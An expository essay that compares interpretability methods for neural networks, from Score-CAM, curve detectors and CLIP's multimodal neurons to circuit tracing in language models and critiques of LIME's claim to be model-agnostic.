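Score-CAM, a method for image classifiers from 2020, combines activations with perturbations. Like Grad-CAM, it builds a heatmap by adding up a network's feature maps, but it chooses their weights by experiment instead of using gradients:

1. Record the feature maps in the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and rescale its values to between 0 and 1.
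3. Multiply the image by each map, so that only the regions where that pattern is active stay visible.
4. Run the network on each masked image and record the score for the class.
5. Turn these scores into weights and add up the weighted maps.

In symbols, if M_k is the rescaled version of feature map A^k, then

s_k = f(x × M_k) − f(blank image)

α_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Score-CAM then combines the maps with the same formula as Grad-CAM.

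Saturation can leave Grad-CAM with a blank map, but not Score-CAM, because Score-CAM measures actual outputs. Score-CAM is slower, since it runs the network once for every feature map, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048. The masked images are also off-distribution, so Score-CAM has the usual problems of masking.

The alarm has no image, but we can imitate Score-CAM by treating the inputs that feed each hidden unit as that unit's map. The map for h1 keeps a and b, the map for h2 keeps c, and the map for h3 keeps a and c. The alarm sounds for all three masked inputs, so each unit gets a weight of 1/3. Adding the weighted maps gives 2/3 for sensor a, 1/3 for sensor b and 2/3 for button c.

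This is wrong, because the two sensors matter equally. Sensor a gets extra credit from h3, which has no effect on the output. When the mask keeps a and c, the button sounds the alarm through h2. Score-CAM credits h3 anyway, because the method changes the input rather than h3 itself. Grad-CAM, applied to the sum before the cap, correctly gave h3 a weight of 0. Combining two families in one algorithm can therefore lose a simpler method's check on whether a unit affects the output.

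### Using one result to choose the next test

Kästner and Crook describe the usual practice in explainable AI as "divide and conquer", in which researchers develop many methods and match each to a situation. They accept that this works for narrow questions, such as which change would get a loan approved. But each method picks up only one kind of information, much as an EEG measures the brain's electrical activity without showing its structure. The results are also not connected to each other, so they don't show how a model works as a whole or how it will behave in new situations.

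One proposal is to study networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers break a task into smaller ones (decomposition), find the part of the network that does each (localisation) and then rebuild the mechanism from its parts to see whether it works (recomposition). Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the same procedure but treats rebuilding as optional. Rabiza adds that heatmaps, although incomplete as explanations, can help identify the parts.

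Kästner and Crook want researchers to keep the existing methods but use them together in one investigation, where a finding from one method becomes a hypothesis to test with another. This is more demanding than checking whether two methods agree, because researchers choose the second method for an experiment that should give a different result if the hypothesis is false.

### The curve detectors in InceptionV1

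Kästner and Crook's main example is a study of ten neurons in InceptionV1, the early image classifier. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, suspected that each neuron detects curves at a particular angle. Their first evidence was activation maximisation, which produced pictures of curves. They then looked for other explanations and tested them:

| Possible mistake | Test | Result |
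|---|---|---|
| The neuron also responds to something quite different | Search for a variety of pictures that excite it | All the pictures showed curves |
| It detects clocks, which are common among the photographs that excite it most | Trace which neurons in the previous layer activated it | The curves in the photographs activated it |
| The researchers see curves because they expect them | Label over 800 photographs without seeing the activations | The labels matched the activations well |
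| It recognises particular curved objects or colours | Draw curves with different angles, bends, colours and fills | Simple drawings excited it strongly, and colour and fill made little difference |
| It responds to any shape at the right angle | Draw corners and gradually round them off | The response grew as the corners became rounder |

The tests combine activations with perturbations. The drawn curves are especially useful because the researchers controlled exactly what changed. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average.

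The evidence from photographs was less clear. For the neuron they studied most closely, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its average activation. Cammarata and colleagues attributed much of the rest to labelling errors. This explanation is convenient but has some support, because tracing the activations revealed faint curves in many of the photographs that the labeller had marked as unrelated.

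These tests established what the neurons respond to, but not how the network computes the response. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced the connections back to the image in *Curve Circuits* (2021). The circuit covers five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be summarised in a sentence or two. Early neurons detect edges, later ones combine them into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those.

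One of the researchers then built a replica by hand-setting the weights of a new network to follow this description. Its neurons responded much like the originals to drawn curves of many sizes and angles, but they lacked the originals' tolerance of different colours and textures.

Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. It is strong evidence that the described algorithm can detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because two networks can respond identically and work differently, as the two versions of the alarm do. Tracing the weights provides most of the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it, and the replica shows that the researchers didn't leave out anything essential for recognising the drawings. Neither step shows how much InceptionV1 relies on curves when it classifies a photograph.

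The study also missed some curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues noticed gaps in the angles that the ten neurons cover, and thought that neurons responding to two angles helped fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found features that respond to curves at some of the missing angles. One of the two-angle neurons split mainly into a feature for each angle and a leftover two-angle feature, which shrank when Gorton increased the sparsity penalty.

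Gorton tested the new features on drawn curves, as the original study had done. This test matters because sparse autoencoders can produce convincing features from random networks. Gorton calls the work a very early report based on examples, but it shows that months of careful work on single neurons left gaps that a different activation-based method could fill.

### Why written labels mislead CLIP

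Kästner and Crook's other example is CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone because of a paper label. They argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this error, but that studying the model's internals made it easy to explain.

OpenAI researchers began with the activations of CLIP's neurons. They generated pictures and collected photographs that strongly excite each neuron. One neuron responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. This suggested that writing could activate the same neurons as the thing it names, and so change CLIP's answer. To test this, they changed the input to trigger a neuron connected with finance, which responded to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. CLIP then classified a dog as a piggy bank.

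Kästner and Crook's account slightly simplifies the history. According to the credits in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. After the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford suggested trying to fool it with text, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that this worked. Observing CLIP's behaviour may therefore have contributed as much to the discovery as reading its activations. The neurons still explain why a label affects CLIP's answer, which a list of successful tricks would not.

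The explanation didn't identify all the parts involved. *Dyslexify* (2025) continued the investigation by training probes on every layer of several CLIP models, and found that information about written text appears abruptly in the second half of the layers. Attention layers, which move information between parts of the image, seemed to add it. The paper then selected a set of attention heads, the separate units within those layers, and ablated their contribution to CLIP's summary of the image. The probes produced a hypothesis, and ablation tested whether the model used the information they had found.

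*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) criticises *Dyslexify* for relying on attention weights to choose the heads, which it argues become noisier as models get deeper. Its alternative splits each head's output into sparse features and estimates their causal effect without labelled images.

OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP often recognised photographs taken in San Francisco, but they couldn't find a neuron for the city, or a simple combination of neurons such as one for "California" and one for "city", that explained this ability. They suspected that the model represented the information in a more complicated form.

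### The alarm explained by all three families

The same approach gives a complete explanation of the alarm. The investigation starts from occlusion's puzzling result that switching off any one input makes no difference:

| Step | Result | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Compare activations across the eight inputs | h1 follows the two sensors and h2 follows the button, which suggests two routes, but h3 is also active | Concluding from occlusion that no input matters |
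| Ablate h1 and h2, first separately and then together | Only ablating both stops the alarm | Concluding from single ablations that no unit matters |
| Ablate h3, alone and with other units, on every input | It never makes a difference | Counting h3 as a third route |
| Write the two routes as a rule, ab + c − abc, and compare it with the alarm on all eight inputs | The rule is always right | Missing a route or counting one twice |

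The last step would catch several errors. If the researcher had missed the button's route, the rule would be ab, which is wrong for three input combinations, and if they had missed the sensors' route, it would be c, which is wrong for one. If they had added the two routes, it would be ab + c, which equals 2 when all three inputs are on.

But checking the rule can't catch the mistake about h3. If the researcher believed in a third route, from sensor a and the button together, their rule would be "both sensors, or the button, or sensor a with the button". This rule gives the right output for every input because the button alone is enough. Only ablation shows that the third route doesn't exist. However, ablations on the one case being explained would not reveal an error in the rule for other inputs.

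Ablating both h1 and h2 puts the network in an unusual state, so the researcher should also confirm the routes with ordinary inputs. With both sensors on and the button off, only h1 is active and the alarm sounds. With only the button on, only h2 is active and the alarm also sounds.

The finished account also makes sense of the other methods' results, from occlusion's zeros to the linear proxy's large weight for the button.

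### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues use all three families to explain how a language model chooses its next word. They fit a proxy to the model's internal calculations, read the proxy's features from the model's activations, and change those features to test the explanation. They apply the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A language model's attention layers move information between words, and its MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of copying activations it predicts what the MLP layers will output. In slightly simplified notation:

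a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the list of activations entering layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the activity of the transcoder's features, and ŷ_ℓ is its prediction of the MLP layer's output. E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to 0. Features at one layer can contribute to every later layer, which shortens the chains of features.

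Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the original model on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same token as the original 50% of the time.

That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they add error terms to correct the transcoder's mistakes. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine where information moves, at their values in the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence of faithfulness.

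The next step is to draw an attribution graph, which connects the words of the prompt to the active features and the output. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the first feature's activity and w_s→t is the weight between them. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, while reducing the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

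The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph showed one route from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from Jordan's name to basketball. Suppressing the features in either route strongly affected the output but affected the other route much less, which supports the idea that the two routes are parallel.

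Another test used the sum 36 + 59. The graph suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the answer by one route and works out its last digit by another. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the last digit of 6 + 6 would have made the answer 92. The test is therefore better evidence for the two routes than for any exact account of the arithmetic.

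### Where circuit tracing fails

The transcoder reconstructs the model's computation imperfectly, with an average error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph represents this error as error terms, which have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a researcher who reaches one can't trace the explanation any further. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware in which the spelling was scrambled. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

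Holding the attention patterns fixed causes a different failure. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that information had moved from option B to the answer, but not why the model attended to that option. The graph also leaves out inactive features, although some answers depend on one feature suppressing another. For instance, the model has features for declining to answer, which it suppresses when it recognises a name.

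Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graph predicts the effect of ablating one feature on another, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. They also changed features in both the original model and the replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short causal chains than for long ones.

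The interventions in the case studies could have been stricter tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, and they picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also often set features to the negative of their normal value instead of 0, which could push the model into the kind of unusual state Grant and colleagues warn about. Large effects in the expected direction are good evidence that a group of features matters, but they don't confirm every connection in the graph.

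The cross-layer design that makes the graphs readable can also hide steps. For a prompt about capital cities, simpler transcoders, each trained on one layer, showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced that chain to features in the first layer. If the original model uses the chain, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

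Other researchers soon began using the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing popular open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the method.

By 2026 some researchers doubted that transcoders were necessary. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features did substantially better than the model's own neurons, but Arora, Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Tracing circuits through neurons would avoid the errors from training a proxy.

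### Is it worth the cost?

A coordinated investigation takes far more work than running LIME. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve detectors but spent months. Circuit tracing requires training a transcoder for each model, and the resulting graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections after pruning.

Kästner and Crook accept that the effort may be justified only when the stakes are high, but suggest that it will fall because findings about one model may apply to others and software can do some of the work. There is some evidence for both. Cammarata and colleagues found curve detectors in every vision model they examined in detail, and in 2026 Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons. But a curve detector is much simpler than whatever makes a language model refuse a request, so it is unclear how much the effort will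 fall for more complex behaviour.

Kästner and Crook also argue that slowness could be an advantage, because requiring a detailed explanation before a system is used would give governments time to respond. That argument supports delaying some uses of AI, but it doesn't show that the explanation is worth the effort. Safety also doesn't always depend on this kind of explanation. They cite the EU's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to understand the systems' capacities and limitations. Extensive testing might meet much of that requirement, although they are right that nobody can test every possible input.

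A related objection is that researchers choose examples that suit their methods. Cammarata and colleagues say they chose curve detectors because curves are easy to draw and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the image. Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on prompts where attention wasn't the crucial part of the calculation, and they describe many others where their graphs were essentially useless. *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' notes on Anthropic's work, reports that about 25% of prompts give satisfying insight.

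These examples show that such explanations are possible, but not how often the approach works. Choosing prompts at random and reporting every failure would give a fairer estimate. This matters because someone who needs a particular decision explained can't switch to an easier case.

### Do networks divide into parts?

The alarm is easy to explain because h1 and h2 compute different things. A large network might not be so neatly divided. *Compressed Computation* (2025) tested this with a small network that had to compute "both are on" for every possible pair of its inputs, as h1 does for the two sensors. The network had a limited number of neurons, and it learned a solution in which every neuron contributes to every output, instead of each neuron handling its own pairs.

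Ablating a neuron in such a network would affect everything slightly and wouldn't reveal a separate route, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects parts to correspond to neurons. But the solution was simple and kept the same form as the network grew, so researchers could still explain it as a general pattern.

Kästner and Crook reply to the objection in a similar way. They allow a part to be a pattern spread across many neurons, not just a neuron or a layer, and they treat divisibility as a matter of degree that researchers can discover only by trying. This is reasonable, but it makes the proposal hard to refute, because a failure to find parts can always be blamed on looking for the wrong kind. A prediction made in advance, such as which behaviours an ablation will change and which it will leave alone, would properly test the claim.

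### Does a combined account predict behaviour better?

Kästner and Crook claim that coordinated investigation gives better predictions of how a model will behave, especially in new situations. The natural test is to compare a combined account with the best single method on the same model. None of the studies of curve detectors, CLIP or circuit tracing described here made this comparison.

The closest evidence comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who used three scores to predict how much ablating a feature would change the model's output. The graph's influence score, which counts both direct and indirect routes, did significantly better than the direct connections alone or the size of the feature's activation. This shows that tracing whole routes is useful. But all three scores come from the same transcoder, so the comparison doesn't include LIME, SHAP or a probe. It also concerns changes inside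 the model, not its responses to new inputs.

The alarm shows why the choice of test matters. The rule ab + c − abc gives the correct output for all eight possible inputs, so a combined account can't do better on that test. Another test is to predict the output for every input under every possible ablation of the three hidden units, including no ablation, which makes 64 cases. The combined account gets all 64 right, while the rule alone, which doesn't account for ablations, gets 46 right.

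That comparison favours the combined account, because the rule was not meant to describe the hidden units. A fairer test for a large model would use inputs unlike those in the study, give each method the same computing and human time, and record the predictions before running the model. If the combined account did no better, a customer or regulator interested only in outputs would have little reason to use it, though an engineer who wants to repair the model might still need it.

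## Do sampling and proxy models undermine the claim to be model-agnostic?

When people call an explanation method model-agnostic, they may mean that:

- it needs only queries to the model, with no access to the inside
- it works equally well on every model
- its result depends only on the model and the case, not on the choices of the person running it.

A method can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. LIME is a good test case because it has "model-agnostic" in its name and relies on both sampled inputs and a proxy model.

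### What LIME needs besides queries

*What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes model-agnostic methods as those that make no specific assumption about a model's architecture. LIME clearly meets this definition because it doesn't use a model's weights or activations, so it runs on a random forest as easily as on a neural network.

LIME does need some information about the data, though. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) explain in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* that, for tables of numbers, LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the data. A bank's engineers have these figures, but a customer usually doesn't. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) note in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that SHAP also relies on sampled data. LIME needs less information for images because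 it can fill a missing patch with that patch's average colour.

LIME needs no access to a model's internals, but it normally uses the probabilities that a classifier returns. A service that returns only "approved" or "refused" gives much less information per query, so someone who can only query it may be unable to run LIME in the usual way.

### Two rankings for the same alarm

Suppose that a method like LIME explains the alarm by switching each input on independently, with probabilities pa, pb and pc, and then fits a linear proxy by least squares. As the number of samples grows, the weights approach these values:

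weight of a = pb(1 − pc)

weight of b = pa(1 − pc)

weight of c = 1 − pa·pb

Sensor a changes the output only when sensor b is on and the button is off, which happens with probability pb(1 − pc). The button changes the output unless both sensors are on. The table compares two sampling rules, and gives each proxy's fidelity (R²) on inputs from its own rule and from the other one:

| Sampling rule | a | b | c | Fidelity, own rule | Fidelity, other rule |
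|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input on half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.73 | −0.39 |
| Sensors on 90% of the time, button 10% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.86 | −0.85 |

For the same alarm and the same case, the button gets three times the weight of a sensor under the first rule, but each sensor gets more than four times the weight of the button under the second. Taking more samples would not remove this difference, because it would only bring the weights closer to the values in the table.

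A fidelity check that used the same sampling rule as the explanation would not reveal the problem either. Each proxy imitates the alarm well on its own samples, but on the other rule's samples it scores below 0, the score for always guessing the alarm's average output.

Both rules are defensible. The first treats the inputs equally, and the second would suit a building where the sensors trip constantly and people rarely press the button.

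The ranking can reverse only if the rule treats some inputs differently from others, for instance by turning each one on as often as it is on in real data. If every input is on with the same probability p, each sensor gets p(1 − p) and the button gets (1 + p)(1 − p), which is always larger. Other methods may be less sensitive to the choice of rule. A Shapley calculation that replaces missing inputs with values from the second rule still ranks the button first in this case, with 0.087 against 0.042 for each sensor.

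A proxy with product terms avoids the reversal. The formula ab + c − abc matches the alarm exactly, so least squares finds it under any sampling rule that covers all eight inputs. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply here because the proxy's class includes the black box. But if the rule never presses the button, the samples contain no information about c. And if the proxy leaves out the three-way product, its weights again depend on the sampling rule. The weight of ab becomes 1 − pc, which is 0.5 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second.

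*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a more general argument for scoring features in groups. It proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can.

### Random error and the sampling rule

Two LIME explanations of the same output can differ because each run used too few samples, or because the runs used different sampling rules. Taking more samples reduces the random error in each run but does not remove differences caused by the sampling rules.

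In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured the random error by explaining an image classifier's outputs for 100 photographs, with ten random seeds each, and comparing the 20 highest-scoring patches from each pair of runs. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. With LIME's default neighbourhood width and more than 2,000 samples, the index was only about 0.4, so two lists of 20 typically shared about 11 patches.

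They blame LIME's weighting. LIME switches off half the patches on average, then gives less weight to copies that differ more from the original. By their formula, with 20 patches and the default width of 0.25, a copy missing half its patches gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost every query is therefore wasted, and a penalty on large coefficients pushes the whole explanation towards zero.

Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weighting into the sampling. It switches each patch on with probability

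p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

where σ is the neighbourhood width, and then counts every copy equally. Tan and colleagues prove that this approaches the same explanation as LIME but needs far fewer samples. Since the limit is the same, GLIME-Binomial reduces random error without removing the dependence on σ. For the alarm, it would approach the same weights that LIME gave earlier in narrow and very wide neighbourhoods.

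Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations at the default width with only 200 to 400 samples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at that width the formula gives each patch only about a one in nine million chance of being switched off. All 400 samples would almost certainly be identical to the original photograph, and identical samples can produce a consistent ranking without showing which patches matter. The results for wider neighbourhoods are more convincing, and GLIME-Binomial needed fewer samples than LIME there too.

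The problem may also be milder in some versions of LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui give a different formula for the default weights, under which a copy with half its patches missing keeps a weight of about 0.5.

Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that the coefficients of LIME for images approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. For a very wide neighbourhood, the limit is

coefficient of patch j = 2 × (average output with patch j on − average output overall)

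The alarm's average output is 5/8 when every input is on half the time. It rises to 1 with the button on and to 3/4 with one particular sensor on, so the formula gives 0.75 for the button and 0.25 for each sensor. These are the weights in the first row of the table.

The proof guarantees little about an ordinary run. The number of samples it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of patches, and includes a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width. In practice, LIME came close to the predicted coefficients for simple models of handwritten digits with five runs of only 1,000 samples each.

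Even for a linear model, the limit depends on more than the model. Each patch's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of

model's weight for the pixel × (pixel's value − replacement value)

For a linear model, the explanation therefore depends on the user's choice of replacement colour but not on their choice of neighbourhood width.

### Where to take the samples

Laugel and colleagues show that when the samples come from too wide an area, features that matter everywhere can hide features that matter only locally. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points and used LIME to explain its predictions for three of them. The boundary between the classes ran in quite different directions near those three points, but LIME's proxies all had similar slopes, which followed the overall shape of the data.

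Their alternative, Local Surrogate, searches outwards from the case until it finds an input with a different prediction, and then takes its samples from a ball around that input. They tested it on four real datasets, again with random forests, and measured how well each proxy separated the black box's two classes close to the case. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Data | LIME | LIME with a narrower neighbourhood | Local Surrogate |
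|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the neighbourhood made little difference, because LIME sampled just as widely and changed only the weights. Moving the samples, as Local Surrogate does, helped much more. But Local Surrogate also measures something slightly different: which features matter at the nearest boundary, which may be some way from the case.

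Tan and colleagues make the user's choice explicit. One version of their method adds normally distributed noise to the photograph, so it needs no replacement colour, and other versions use different kinds of noise. No version had the highest fidelity at every distance from the case being explained. A user who knows which distance is relevant can choose the best version for it, but can't learn that distance from the model.

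### Does LIME work equally well on every model?

Laugel and colleagues write that the choice of classifier "does not matter" because their approach is model-agnostic. They tested only random forests on the real datasets, so they have no evidence that the approach would do equally well on other models. A linear proxy can imitate a linear model perfectly, but on the alarm its fidelity is only 0.73.

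How closely explanation methods agree also depends on the model. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's five highest-scoring patches with those from Integrated Gradients. The Jaccard index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small pictures, but only 0.35 for Inception v3 on larger photographs. A random forest's output is flat almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients scores every feature 0, while LIME can still give useful scores.

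A more basic difficulty is that a method may run on any model without justifying the same conclusions about each one. Günther and colleagues make this precise in their definition of an informative explanation. In the November 2026 version of their paper, the recipient starts with the set of models that their background knowledge allows, such as all decision trees, and narrows it after learning the output for the case being explained. An explanation is informative if it then rules out a pattern of outputs on other inputs that was still possible.

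An explanation has to do more than rule out a few models. Suppose the recipient knows that the black box is a decision tree with at most three levels, and the explanation is its gradient at the case being explained. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so the gradient is almost always 0. A gradient of 0 rules out trees that jump exactly at that case, but the remaining trees can still produce every pattern of outputs that was possible before.

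The table adds anchors and counterfactuals to their results for gradients and SHAP. An anchor consists of a rule, such as "income above £30,000 and no missed payments", and the rule's precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as the case being explained.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | Informative if the recipient also knows |
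|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable, even with a limit on the size of its gradient | A limit on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's maximum depth, or a limit on the function's slope and its score at the counterfactual |

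An anchor with 100% precision is informative for trees of any depth, because it gives the output for a whole region. The nearest counterfactual is also informative for every model in its row, because all inputs closer to the case must get the original output. However, programs that search for counterfactuals usually aren't guaranteed to find the nearest one.

All the negative results hold for the reason given earlier for gradients. A sufficiently complicated model can match almost any explanation by changing its behaviour in a tiny part of the input space. If the recipient knows that a model is exactly linear, one output and one gradient determine it. If the model may also have wiggles, however small, the gradient at one point becomes uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations can be just as uninformative as one.

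The alarm shows how much difference background knowledge makes. Suppose the recipient knows that the alarm is one of the 256 possible yes/no rules for three yes/no inputs, and that the linear proxy's weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 come from sampling all eight input combinations equally. Only two of the 256 rules give those weights: the actual alarm, and the rule that needs the button and at least one sensor. The proxy's intercept is 0 for the actual alarm and −0.25 for the other rule, so the recipient can identify the alarm from the proxy even though the proxy describes it poorly.

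The definition is strict for complicated models, because an explanation could make some patterns of outputs much less likely and still not count as informative if it rules none out. Günther and colleagues leave that problem to future work, and say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. The definition is also lenient, since an informative explanation may rule out only one pattern, of little interest to the recipient. Their results cover only tabular data.

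### Would raising this feature raise the output?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine narrower questions, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output on some comparison data.
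- If the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem is about a user who looks at a feature's score and decides between two possible behaviours near the case, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. In the worst case,

chance of recognising a rise ≤ 1 − chance of recognising a fall

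Tossing a coin does equally well, since it is right half the time in either situation.

For example, suppose one model uses the earlier risk score 3x − x², where x is a person's number of loans, and another uses a score equal to x. Both scores are 2 for someone with two loans and 0 for someone with none. If the baseline is having no loans, the two loans must get an attribution of 2 in both models. Yet a third loan would lower the first risk score to 0 and raise the second to 3.

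Bilodeau and colleagues prove that almost any local behaviour can occur with any attribution score, because the score depends partly on the model's outputs far from the case being explained. The proof applies to any class of models that can join enough straight pieces together, including ordinary neural networks. It assumes features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover the alarm. Linear models are an exception, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. This is consistent with Günther and colleagues' results, because a recipient who knows only the gradient can't tell how small a change has to be for the gradient to be reliable.

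A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did well on images. The image result may not apply to LIME as people normally use it, because the experiment treated every pixel as a separate feature instead of grouping pixels into patches.

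They recommend changing the feature and querying the model repeatedly instead. This requires no proxy or access to the model's internals, and it works on any model that accepts the altered inputs. But the user has to specify exactly which change to test, and a broad question may take a great many queries.

### Checking explanations from outside

People who cannot choose their own queries are in a much weaker position. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a group, such as job applicants, who pool their data, decisions and explanations. In their setup, each explanation is a simple rule that should match the model within a region around one applicant. The group can test a rule only against other applicants who happen to fall in its region.

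Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases the group needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all cases in the smallest region. If that region contains one case in a million, the group needs something like a million cases.

Accurate explanations may require even smaller regions. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

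They conclude that auditors need more access to the model, and perhaps to its parameters or training data. Letting auditors choose their own queries would already help a lot, because they could send many inputs from a single region instead of waiting for real applicants. However, a model may behave differently on synthetic queries than on real cases. Passing the check would also show only fidelity, not faithfulness.

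### Two replies on behalf of LIME

One reply is that the sampling rule is part of the question an explanation answers. The alarm's two sets of weights are both correct, but they describe average behaviour in different buildings, one where every input is on half the time and one where the sensors trip constantly. A method can depend on the sampling rule and still be model-agnostic, just as a fuel consumption test can depend on the route and still work on any make of car.

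This reply works if the person who wants the explanation knows the rule and cares about that average. Often the rule is a software default, and the reader sees only the weights. Someone asking why the alarm sounded today may not care about averages. A simple safeguard would be to state the rule and show the weights under at least one other rule. For the alarm, this would show that the ranking isn't stable.

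The other reply is that "model-agnostic" only describes the access a method needs to the model. Tan and colleagues use the term this way, and contrast LIME with methods that need a model's gradients. On this definition, the reversal and the impossibility theorems are not objections, because they concern what an explanation shows rather than what is needed to produce it.

That is the better definition, but "model-agnostic" suggests more. Laugel and colleagues remark that the classifier doesn't matter, which shows how easily "runs on any model" becomes "works on any model". By contrast, the results of Günther and colleagues show that a person can run SHAP without assuming anything about the model, but needs assumptions about it to draw safe conclusions from the scores.

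### Do the tools create what they explain?

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) take a more radical view in *Emergent, not Immanent*. They reject the idea that an explanation exists inside a model before anyone extracts it. They draw on the philosopher Karen Barad, who argues that an observer, an instrument and the thing observed take shape together, with no fixed boundaries beforehand. On this view, an explanation emerges from a particular combination of model, tool, person and context.

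Morreale and colleagues compare most explanation methods to lenses or mirrors. People who treat a heatmap as a lens think it shows what is in the model, while people who treat it as a mirror accept some distortion but still assume it reflects an original. Morreale and colleagues prefer to compare explanation to diffraction, in which overlapping waves form a pattern that depends on the whole experimental arrangement. In practice, this means comparing several explanations and studying where they differ.

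The criticism has also been extended to activation-based methods. A probe detects only categories that a researcher has chosen. In Anthropic's circuit-tracing work, researchers grouped several features under the label "Michael Jordan", although some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. The label therefore reflects the researchers' choices as well as the model's behavior.

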